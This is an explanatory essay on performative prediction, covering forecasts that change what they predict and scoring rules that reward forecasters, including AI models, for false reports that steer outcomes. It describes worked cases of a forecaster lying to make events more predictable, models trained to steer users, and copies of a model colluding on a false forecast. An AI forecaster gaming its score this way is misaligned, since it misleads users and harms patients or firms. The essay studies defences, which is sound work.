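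If the hospital can treat only 100 patients, treating group B leaves 80 survivors in total and treating group A leaves 105. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that models used for treatment decisions estimate the outcome under each treatment, which they call "prediction under interventions". The doctor's choice between treatments doesn't make any of these projections wrong.

They are hard to obtain because each past patient shows what happened under only one treatment. Including the treatment as an input and switching it on and off can mislead. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a heart-disease model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Switching off the medication input lowers the predicted risk to 11%. The drug doesn't cause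 heart disease, but people who take it have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model doesn't include that history.

To correct for this, developers need records of every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can prove that they have them all. Randomised trials avoid the problem, but they tend to be small and to exclude many of the patients doctors see in practice. For life support, such trials are often ethically unacceptable because, as Mertens and colleagues point out, testing a credible poor prognosis means keeping someone alive in the state that everyone hoped to avoid.

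*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes a remedy that is easier to carry out, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This limits how far a model can learn from its own decisions, but it leaves less data, and the remaining patients are not typical. Elmer and colleagues make the same objection to leaving out patients whose life support ended early, because doctors chose those patients for how ill they looked.

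### Testing the deployment

A hospital can also test directly whether using a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors or wards and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. In the invented example, about 55% of patients would survive on wards without the model and 40% on wards with it. The trial would detect this harm even if nobody knew its cause, and despite the model's higher AUC.

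Randomising whole wards requires more patients than randomising individuals, because patients on the same ward resemble one another and each adds less information. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can take years, by which time the patients, treatments and perhaps the model have changed. A developer who updates the model every few months would never have trial results for the current version. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is faster, but other changes at the hospital can easily be mistaken for the model's effect.

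Hospitals could instead continually withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients, which would show how good its predictions are when nobody acts on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger those patients once doctors depend on the model. They propose estimating how much the treatment lowers the risk and adding the prevented events back into the calculation. This recovered the model's true performance almost exactly in their simulations, where they knew the truth. A hospital would again have to assume that it had recorded everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. The method also covers only models that make a single yes-or-no prediction for each patient and influence doctors only by raising an alarm.

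Even a well-run trial measures the model together with the people using it. If doctors ignore most of the model's advice, the trial will show little effect, whether the model is good or harmful. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore suggest recording how often doctors follow the model. If they followed it half the time, the results would be a poor guide to its effects in a hospital where doctors always follow it.

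## How much influence does a forecaster gain when decision-makers rely on it?

People's *reliance* on a forecast is the weight they give it when deciding what to do. The more they rely on it, the steeper the response function becomes. If a hospital's doctors follow a model half the time, the hospital gets roughly half of the model's effect, whether good or bad.

Suppose that a company will survive the year only if its lenders renew their loans. Judging by its accounts alone, its chance of failure is b. But the lenders also read a published forecast p and give it the weight w, so the true chance of failure becomes

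f(p) = (1 − w)b + wp

The slope of f is simply w. Suppose b is 0.2, but the forecaster misreads the accounts and publishes 0.4.

| Lenders' reliance (w) | True chance of failure | Increase caused by the forecast | Remaining error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | none | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 18 points | 2 points |
| 1 | 0.40 | 20 points | none |

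As reliance grows, the mistake does more damage and becomes harder to detect. If the forecaster made the same mistake about a thousand such companies and the lenders' reliance was 0.9, about 380 would fail. That is close to the predicted 400, so the forecaster would look well calibrated.

At any reliance w below 1, the only correct forecast is still 0.2. A forecaster who publishes last year's failure rate each year will approach 0.2, with each correction multiplying the remaining gap by w. The gap falls below one percentage point after five corrections if w is 0.5, and after 29 if w is 0.9. When w is 1, every forecast is correct, so nothing prompts a correction.

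In this example the lenders' beliefs translate directly into failures. Usually the slope also depends on how much people's decisions affect the event. A farmer who trusts a rain forecast completely still has no effect on the rain. The slope can also be negative, as when drivers avoid a road because they expect a jam.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how far a firm can move people by changing its predictions:

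P = the maximum, over f in F, of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of people and F is the set of predictive models the firm could use. Person u's current data is z(u), and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm used model f. The sum is over everyone in U, and E averages over chance. P is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by switching to another model in F.

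To apply this to the lenders, we treat the company as the only member of U and its chance of failure as its data. If the forecaster now publishes 0.2 but could publish anything from 0 to 1, publishing 1 would change the chance of failure the most, by 0.8w. With w at 0.5, the forecaster's power is 0.4. If a regulator forbade changes of more than five percentage points, that power would be 0.025. A forecaster's power therefore depends on what it is free to publish as well as on who relies on its forecasts.

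An investigator can estimate P without knowing how the firm's model works or what the firm wants. Trying out a single change gives a lower limit, because the maximum must be at least that large. But P measures only what a firm could do, and a firm with a lot of power may never use it. (If P is small, the firm has little to gain from steering anyone, a point that matters for incentives.)

Hardt and colleagues also studied what limits this power. In their model, people change their own features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. Nobody will put more into these changes than they would gain from using the service instead of the next best alternative. A firm that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, because it can get everyone to change as much as they are willing to. If two firms offer identical services, the power of each can fall to zero.

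That last result comes from a very simple market that only partly resembles forecasting. A lender who distrusts one forecast can check another, but this gives little protection if both forecasters are making the same mistake.

### Moving a search result down one place

The best field measurement of performative power comes from online search. A search ranking is a sort of forecast, since it puts first the result the user is expected to find most useful. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures how much rearranging search results in this way affects what people click on.

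A browser extension built for the study rearranged search results before the page appeared. For each search, it chose an arrangement at random, such as leaving the page unchanged, swapping two results, or hiding the advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months from September 2023, 85 people made about 57,000 clicks with the extension installed, nearly all on Google.

The top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%. When it moved down two places, it lost 27 percentage points, more than half its traffic. On the small share of pages that had a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks from the combined effect of advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place.

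Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so the clicks would have seemed to confirm any of these rankings. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. But position wasn't the only influence on clicks, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so they may not be typical, but the Commission's case reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. A bigger limitation is that clicking on a poor search result wastes only a few seconds, whereas people deciding whether to lend money would presumably look further down the page. The experiment also measured only the immediate effect of small changes that users did not seem to notice. An earlier experiment with Bing, discussed in the Commission's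 investigation, ended after a week because the rearranged results were too poor. Google's short-term influence over users may therefore be larger than the influence it could sustain.

### Do election forecasts keep voters at home?

Psychologists measure reliance more directly with the *weight of advice*. They ask someone for an estimate, show them advice, and ask again. A person who starts at 40%, reads a forecast of 80% and moves to 60% has moved halfway to the forecast, so the weight is 0.5. In laboratory experiments, people have often given an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, although they can quickly lose trust in the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The weight of advice corresponds to w in the lenders' example, but laboratory experiments can't measure how people's new beliefs will affect an actual event.

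Elections are a natural place to look for that effect. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) examines forecasts that give a candidate's probability of winning instead of an expected share of the vote. The two are easy to confuse. If a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, the chance of winning is 84%. A reader who mistakes that 84% for a vote share may expect a landslide and see no point in voting.

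In a survey experiment and a voting game, Westwood and colleagues found that probabilistic forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. They also found, in survey data from the 2016 American election, that people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted.

In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, republished by R-bloggers, Westwood and colleagues accept that they cannot say whether forecasts were decisive in Hillary Clinton's 2016 defeat. The New York Times had put her chance of winning at 85% and the website FiveThirtyEight at 71%, and Clinton recalled people apologising to her for not having voted. But iMediaEthics objected that their study did not rest on what voters did in 2016. The post *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) quotes a researcher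 who found no effect on voting intentions.

Even if forecasts reduce turnout, they change the result only if they discourage one side more than the other. Suppose the forecast of 84% keeps 1% of the leader's supporters at home and 0.5% of the opponent's. The leader's expected vote share drops from 52% to about 51.9%, and the chance of winning from 84% to about 83%. In a large country, several hundred thousand people could stay at home and the response function would still be almost flat.

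Forecasts probably affect votes more in a primary, where several similar candidates compete within one party. Voters who would be content with any of three candidates have good reason to back whichever one can win. *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) makes this distinction and suggests that polls affect votes much less in a general election between two opposing parties.

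People rely on presidential election forecasts even though nobody can really check them. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper by Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to show which forecasters are any good. They also say that the forecasts influence campaign strategy, an effect that doesn't depend on voters misunderstanding probabilities.

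### How good AI forecasters have become

AI forecasters can be tested on hundreds of questions at a time, and in 2026 they roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. On Metaculus, the top bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024. The gap widened in the first half of 2025 but had narrowed to 1.25 points by spring 2026. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot there in the summer, so the best individual people are still ahead on Metaculus.

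De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, in late August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

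ForecastBench takes some of its questions from regularly published data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi AI's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions too.

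One weakness of the market questions is that forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A forecaster could therefore have done very well by copying the price.

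*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises a similar objection. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices shifted to imply that American interest rates would stop rising. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with the market. This is a reasonable worry about systems that depend on prices, but it hardly applies to questions without a market price, where the AI systems do at least as well.

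All of these scores also come from questions whose outcomes the forecasts hardly affected. For example, nobody closed a bank because a Metaculus bot predicted that it would fail. Scores earned when almost nobody relies on a system are weak evidence of how accurate it would be if many people acted on its forecasts.

### Who acts on AI forecasts

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes companies that use AI forecasters to trade shares and to bet on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. The profit figures come from the companies' founders.

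Governments seem slower to rely on forecasts, apart from special cases such as India's monsoon forecasts. Alexander considers politicians hard to persuade and expects people who work on AI safety to be much more willing to use forecasts for policy and grants. But these people most want forecasts of AI progress, which forecasters keep underestimating. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year, but it did solve one.

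Companies rely more heavily on an older kind of forecast, the demand forecast. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) note in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* that retailers reorder some goods automatically based on these forecasts. The forecasts can therefore take effect without anyone believing them.

Suppose a shop's software predicts that customers will buy 100 loaves and orders 100, but 200 customers each want one. The shop sells all 100 and the forecast looks perfect. Each loaf added to the forecast adds one sale until the forecast reaches true demand, so the slope of sales against the forecast is 1 up to that point and 0 beyond it. Unless someone counts the customers who leave without bread, the shop can detect the software's errors only when the order is too large.

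Rostami-Tabar and colleagues cite a Google data scientist's view that flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse of Target Canada, which lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores. This is strong evidence that forecasting errors can be expensive, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts also changed what customers wanted.

It is harder to find a documented case of an AI forecast or a prediction market changing the event it predicted. Traders on the betting site PredictIt have invented polls to fool one another, but this affects the market price rather than the election. When someone put the chance at 25% that El Salvador's bitcoin reserve would soon be worth $1 billion, President Nayib Bukele replied, "I could do the funniest thing right now". He could have made the forecast more likely to come true by buying bitcoin, but his joke doesn't show that he bought any.

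The effect on companies' financial reports is better documented. Investors use software to judge the tone of these reports, and a dictionary published in 2011 lists words that the software should treat as negative. After it was published, companies that expected many machine readers used those words less, relative to close synonyms. This changed the data used in the predictions, but not necessarily how the businesses performed.

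### When everyone uses the same forecaster

Suppose 100 lenders each rely on a forecast that is typically ten points too high or too low. If they use 100 separate forecasters whose errors are unrelated, most of the errors cancel, and the average forecast is typically off by 10/√100, or one point. If they all use the same forecaster, the average is typically off by ten points. With w at 0.5, the company's chance of failure shifts by half a point in the first case and by five points in the second.

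Most real forecasters are somewhere in between, because they read the same news and use similar methods. If N forecasters have a typical error σ and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ at 0.5, the average of the 100 forecasts is typically off by 7.1 points. Adding a million more forecasters of the same kind would hardly reduce that error.

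Influence adds up in the same way. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, people divide evenly among firms, so one of ten firms can move only a tenth of the people by changing its predictions. If the firms collude, they have the power of a monopoly. Lenders who all choose the same forecaster give it that power without collusion. If w is 0.5 and the forecaster raises its forecast by 20 points, the company's chance of failure would change by ten points, compared with one point if only a tenth of the lenders used that forecaster.

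Forecasters that look separate may also share a model. Metaculus surveyed the makers of the bots in its spring 2026 tournament. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the ten best bots whose makers responded, excluding Metaculus's own, all used some version of GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. An error that GPT-5.4 learned in training could easily appear in all nine, though the survey doesn't show how closely the bots' errors agreed, since the makers could give them different instructions and sources.

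Market prices are another common source. If AI forecasters start from the market price and traders then bet on their forecasts, the price partly reflects itself. A mistaken price would then take longer to correct, for the same reason that the lenders' forecaster needed 29 corrections when w was 0.9.

However, having many forecasters doesn't guarantee better forecasts. When Metaculus pooled all 274 of its summer bots, their combined forecasts trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, although the ten best bots together almost matched the professionals. People who switch from a poor forecaster to a good one that everybody else uses will usually make better decisions, even though they add to the damage when that forecaster is wrong.

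A very large forecaster can also coordinate the people who rely on it in a way that small ones can't. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. If everyone's navigation app recommends the same side road, that road jams and the forecast is wrong. Several apps with different errors might spread the drivers out by luck. An app that every driver used could send some of them each way and predict both journey times correctly. A small app would have to guess what the others were about to recommend.

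## When does rewarding accuracy reward steering the outcome?

An app that every driver follows can partly choose which journey times come true. Suppose it can send the concert crowd home by the main road, where the trip takes 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10. Or it can send them on a long detour, which takes 50 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 2. The developer marks the app by its squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and the actual time. For any forecast, the average squared error is

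(forecast − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. A forecaster with no influence can reduce only the first term, by reporting the average honestly. The app can reduce both. If it forecasts honestly, its average squared error is 100 on the main road and 4 on the detour, so it gets a better mark by making everyone's journey 20 minutes longer. Even a false forecast of 45 minutes for the detour would get a better mark (25 + 4 = 29) than the truth about the main road.

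For a yes-or-no event with forecast p and true chance q, the formula becomes (p − q)² + q(1 − q). *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses the same split. The second term is largest when q is 0.5 and is zero when the event is certain or impossible. The quadratic score is 1 minus twice the sum, so a forecaster can raise it by being more accurate or by making the event easier to predict.

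### Scoring the bank-run forecast

The newspaper whose forecast influences a bank run could have published any of three correct forecasts: 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Suppose it rewards its forecaster using the quadratic score, and the forecaster knows how readers will react.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.820 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
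| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

Two of the honest forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, have the same expected score. A forecaster who had to be honest, and otherwise cared only about the score, could choose between them by tossing a coin, even though the choice would greatly affect the bank's chance of survival.

But the highest score goes to announcing that a run is certain, rather than to an honest forecast. This announcement gains 1 point if the run happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. It is false, since about one such bank in nineteen would survive. It scores higher because it frightens more depositors, and the gain in predictability outweighs the lost accuracy. At the other end of the scale, a forecast of 3% also scores higher than the honest 10%.

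The newspaper could favour the safe bank and still use a strictly proper score, as Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022) show in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. One such score gives the forecaster a one-point bonus if no run occurs and subtracts the squared error. The bonus doesn't change what a forecaster without influence would report. But here the forecast influences the outcome, so the honest 0.1 would average 0.81 points and the honest 0.9 only 0.01. The forecaster would still misreport the risk, announcing about 2% when the true chance was 8%.

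### Why a small lie pays

In a simpler case, lenders read a forecast of whether a company will fail. Suppose the company's accounts imply a 20% chance of failure and the lenders give the forecast a weight of 0.25, so a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.15 + 0.25p. The only honest forecast is 0.2.

If the forecaster publishes 0.19 instead, the true chance falls to 0.1975. The small inaccuracy lowers the average score by about 0.0001, but the company's fate becomes slightly easier to predict, which raises the score by 0.0030. The loss from a small lie grows with the square of the lie's size, while the gain from moving the outcome grows in proportion to the lie's size. A small enough lie in the right direction therefore raises the average score, except in special cases. One such case, under the quadratic score, is an honest forecast of exactly 50%, where a small shift in the chance makes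 almost no difference to how predictable the outcome is.

The forecaster scores best by publishing 0.05, which lowers the true chance of failure to about 0.16. But if the accounts implied an 80% chance of failure, the forecaster would score best by publishing 0.95, which would raise the true chance to about 0.84. The score therefore rewards the forecaster for helping companies that would probably have survived and for harming those already in trouble.

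Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any strictly proper score and any honest forecast other than 0 or 1, they can construct a response function under which a false report scores higher. The function can even have a slope below 1 and a single fixed point, the best-behaved case for a forecaster trying to be correct. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, again leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1.

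Treutlein and colleagues compare the forecaster to a trader who holds many securities that pay $1 each if a candidate wins. If buying another one makes the candidate more likely to win, the trader may overpay for it, because the purchase raises the value of all the others. They conclude that oracles which maximise such a score "essentially act like agents". They assume that the forecaster knows the response function and deliberately maximises the score.

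### How large the errors get

For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues' upper limit on the error works out as

|p − f(p)| ≤ slope of f × |p − 0.5|

In the lenders' case this is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, which is exactly the gap between the published 5% and the true 16.25%. A forecaster with little influence therefore can't gain by lying much. But the error doesn't keep growing as the forecaster becomes more influential:

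| Lenders' reliance | Forecast with the best score | True chance of failure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 11 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 2 points |

High reliance makes a deliberately false forecast as hard to detect as an honest mistake. At a reliance of 0.9, announcing that the company cannot fail cuts its chance of failure from 20% to 2%, so the forecast is only two points off. If a company's accounts implied an 80% chance of failure, announcing that it was certain to fail would raise that chance to 98%.

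Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and searched for the best-scoring report under each, giving up on 52 that took more than two minutes. In the other 948 cases, the average distance between the report and the truth was 0.100, about the same as the error from wrongly moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138.

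The size of the errors depended somewhat more on the honest forecast than on the strength of the influence. Errors were larger when the honest forecast gave the five outcomes very unequal chances, which fits the lenders' example, where the forecaster has no reason to lie at 50%. The simulations show that large errors are easy to produce, but they don't estimate how much real forecasters would gain by lying. The simulated influence was strong, with an average slope of about 0.56 in the steepest direction, judging by the line fitted to the results, and few real forecasters could be sure of having that much influence.

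The size of the error that can be rewarded also depends on the scoring rule. With a slope of 0.25, the quadratic score can reward errors of up to 12.5 percentage points, while Treutlein and colleagues found a limit of about 5 for the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score's penalty for false certainty has no limit, so a forecaster can't gain by declaring a company completely safe. But even a small error can matter a great deal near 0 or 1. A forecaster who reports a 0.1% risk when the true risk is 1% is off by less than one point but understates the risk by a factor of ten.

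### Scores designed to keep the error small

One can try to design a score under which lying hardly pays. Let G(p) be the average score of an honest forecast p. Its slope G′ measures how much the forecaster gains when the honest forecast becomes slightly higher, and its curvature G″ measures how severely the score punishes a misreport. If the best report is neither 0 nor 1, its error is

p − f(p) = slope of f × G′(p)/G″(p)

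For the quadratic score, the ratio G′/G″ is p − 0.5, which leads to the limit above. The solution is a curve whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. For the exponential G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large K keeps it small. If the slope of the response function is at most 0.5, setting K to 50 limits the error to at most one percentage point.

That score is close to useless in practice. The penalty for a small misreport also grows as e^(Kp), so with K at 50 it is more than 4,000 times as large at 67% as at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert might stand to lose millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI model trained on such a score might predict much worse near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that any score which keeps the error very small must have similarly uneven stakes.

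The exponential score also favours one outcome over the other. In the bank-run case, its value rises with p, so the forecaster would choose a forecast near 0.9 and the bank would probably fail. A mirror-image version would lead to a forecast near 0.1. Either version would make the forecast almost honest, but the newspaper would have to choose between them.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. The forecaster can misreport one outcome's probability to change the actual probability of another. In a three-way election, for example, overstating B's chances relative to C's might split A's opponents and make A's victory more certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the general result by constructing a response of this kind for any score. The unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the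 forecaster's influence.

### Auditing the forecaster

Another approach is to fine forecasters who misreport. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model in which the true chance moves towards the forecast, as in the lenders' example. The chance that an audit catches a lie grows with the square of the lie's size.

Suppose the forecaster's pay falls by the squared error, and the chance of getting caught equals the square of the misreport. In the lenders' case, with a reliance of 0.25 and an honest forecast of 0.2, the forecaster publishes 0.05 if there are no fines. A fine of 1, as large as the worst possible squared error, raises the published forecast to 0.15, and a fine of 10 raises it to about 0.19.

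No fine, however large, gets it all the way to 0.2. Audits rarely catch a very small lie, so the expected fine for one is smaller than the gain from moving the outcome. Chan proves this for every strictly proper score, except when the honest forecast is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan therefore proposes to stop rewarding accuracy. A forecaster who receives a flat fee and faces an audit can do better only by reducing the chance of a fine, which means reporting honestly. This might work for human experts, whose employers could inspect their notes, but Chan acknowledges that it's unclear how to fine an algorithm. The auditor would also need to recognise a false probability, and anyone who could do that reliably would have little need for the forecaster.

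### Asking what each action would lead to

Users deciding what to do can ask for a projection under each action and then pick the action with the best projected outcome, as hospitals can when choosing between treatments. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it.

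If the unit asks for a single forecast, exactly 70% scores best. That forecast just misses the threshold, so the patients don't get the care and 90% of them die. The forecast is 20 points too low, but it still scores 0.74. Any forecast above 70% would save most of these patients but score less than 0.2, because only 20% would die.

Suppose the unit instead asks for two projections of the death rate, and the honest answers are 90% without the care and 20% with it. If the forecaster reports these, the unit provides the care and the forecaster scores 0.68. If the forecaster falsely claims that 95% would die even with the care, the unit withholds it. Then 90% of the patients die, as projected, which is 70 more deaths per 100 patients than after the honest forecast, and the forecaster scores 0.82.

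Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. The scores test only the projection for the action the user takes, so a forecaster can influence the choice with false projections for the other actions. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the user always takes the action that looks best. A score that treats outcomes differently might prevent it, but the user has to build their own preferences into that score.

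Prediction markets have a similar problem even when they pay traders only for improving on the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows that solar's chance is actually 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind.

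If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the trader added nothing to the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar and the trader earns 2/9 of a point for the correction. Solar and wind are about equally hard to predict here. The trader steers the company towards solar because the trader knows more than the market about solar.

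### Choosing at random

The user can remove this incentive by sometimes taking an action that looks worse. Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters do strictly better by being honest about every action only if the user has some chance of taking each one. The user also has to adjust the scores, for instance by dividing each one by the probability of the action taken. If the intensive care unit gives patients the option that looks worse 1% of the time, it multiplies the scores from those cases by 100. Each projection then counts equally on average, however likely the unit was to act on it, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice.

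This method harms patients even when the forecaster is honest. If 10,000 patients need the extra care, 100 of them go without it and about 70 more people die. Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random. A smaller probability of acting at random would harm fewer patients, but training a model this way would then require far more data, because the cases that reveal a lie would be rarer.

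Chen and colleagues also consider asking the expert only to recommend an action. The company could pay the expert if the chosen plant makes a profit, which gives the expert a reason to recommend wind. The company then doesn't have to make any choices at random, but it openly rewards the expert for the outcome and gets no probabilities it can trust.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers a way to get both good outcomes and accurate forecasts. The user rewards the forecaster mainly for good outcomes and adds an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse action attractive. Suppose the unit gives 1 point for each survivor and up to 0.5 for accuracy. An honest forecaster scores at least 0.8 per patient, because 80% survive with care. A forecaster who persuades the unit not to provide care can score at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, because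 only 10% survive without it.

This works only if the unit knows in advance that the best action is better than the others by more than the bonus. The unit must also be able to say what a good outcome is worth, which is easy if only survival matters, but not if patients also care about pain or disability.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one only for outscoring the others. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's, so the two rewards always add up to zero. If one steers the unit towards a more predictable outcome, both scores rise by the same amount and the difference stays the same.

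The user also needs a rule for what to do when the forecasters disagree. In the main version, the user believes the more favourable projection for each action and then takes the action that looks best. If both forecasters have the same information, neither kind of lie can last:

- Suppose one forecaster claims that 95% of patients would die even with the extra care. The other can report the true 20%. The unit believes the more favourable figure and provides the care, and the honest forecaster wins by 1.125 points.
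- Suppose instead that one forecaster claims that only 10% would die without the care. The unit believes this and withholds it. The other forecaster can report the true 90% without changing the unit's decision, and wins when the patients die.

Two forecasters who told the same lie would tie at zero, and either could then gain by telling the truth. So in any equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only their own report, the user takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that result. Ordinary rivalry between forecasting companies would not be enough, because two companies can both profit when the world becomes easier to predict.

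The forecasters may still be wrong about actions the user doesn't take, although a wildly false projection would give a rival a chance to profit. A user who wants honest projections for other actions too can choose at random, but only among actions they find acceptable. The intensive care unit would never have to withhold care it knew to be vital.

The descriptions of the actions also have to be detailed enough. If a user asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence what they order. Detailed descriptions produce very many possible actions, but the user can repeatedly divide them into two halves and ask which half contains the better choice. About ten questions are enough for 1,000 actions.

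Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose the actions with the best projected results. Hudson deliberately trained models in a way that accounted for their effect on the user's choice. Models trained with the ordinary logarithmic score became very accurate about the actions the user took and much less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results soon stopped improving. Models trained with the zero-sum score became more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving.

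In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. One method had the same model make two slightly different predictions and scored them against each other. This reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for influence did. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate prediction then scores better if the user takes the action on which the two differ.

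This is encouraging, but the theory depends heavily on the forecasters having the same information. Suppose one forecaster wrongly believes solar has a 2/3 chance of making a profit and the other knows it is 1/3, while both correctly put wind at 2/5. A company that believes the more favourable projection would choose solar, even though both forecasters were honest. Averaging the two projections wouldn't help, because solar would still come out ahead at 1/2. Hudson acknowledges that the theory needs to be extended to forecasters who know different things. The competition also removes only the incentive from the score. If a model had a separate goal that favoured patients dying, two copies of it could coordinate on the same false forecast and accept a tie.

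### Scoring the gap alone

The trouble comes from the variance term, so one could try to leave it out of the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows how to do this, after proving that ordinary scores cannot solve the problem in general. Even if a forecast affects the outcome only through the user's choice of action, the user might respond to every honest report with an action whose outcome is hard to predict, and to some false report with an action whose outcome is easy to predict. Any ordinary score that is higher for the easy action would then reward the false report.

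The proposed score charges the forecaster only for the gap between the forecast and the true chance. Nobody can observe the true chance of a single event, but one can estimate the gap from several similar cases. If the forecaster gives n cases the same probability p, and the event happens in a share s of them, the estimate of the squared gap is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for luck, since even a perfect forecast rarely matches the observed share exactly. The estimate is right on average when n is at least 2.

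Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks and uses this score. The honest forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have an average penalty of zero, while announcing that a run is certain has an average penalty of 0.054², or about 0.003. The forecaster no longer has a reason to lie or to prefer the more predictable outcomes. But the score doesn't favour the safe banks either, so whether they survive depends on how the forecaster happens to choose among the honest forecasts.

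Under the same score, the forecaster gains nothing from the lie in the intensive care unit, but it isn't penalized for it either. An honest forecaster has an average penalty of zero, and so does one that claims the extra care is useless, because the unit then withholds the care and 90% of the patients die, as projected. For the lie to be penalized, the unit would still have to give a few patients the option that looks worse. If 1% of them received the extra care anyway, the average penalty for the lie would be about 0.006. The unit wouldn't need to know that the figure was exactly 1%, as it would if it had to divide each score by the probability of the action.

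This estimate would need at least two similar patients for each option. A single large bank or a presidential election has no such group, so the estimate could not separate a forecaster's accuracy from how predictable the outcome was.

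## Which ways of training a predictor teach it to steer?

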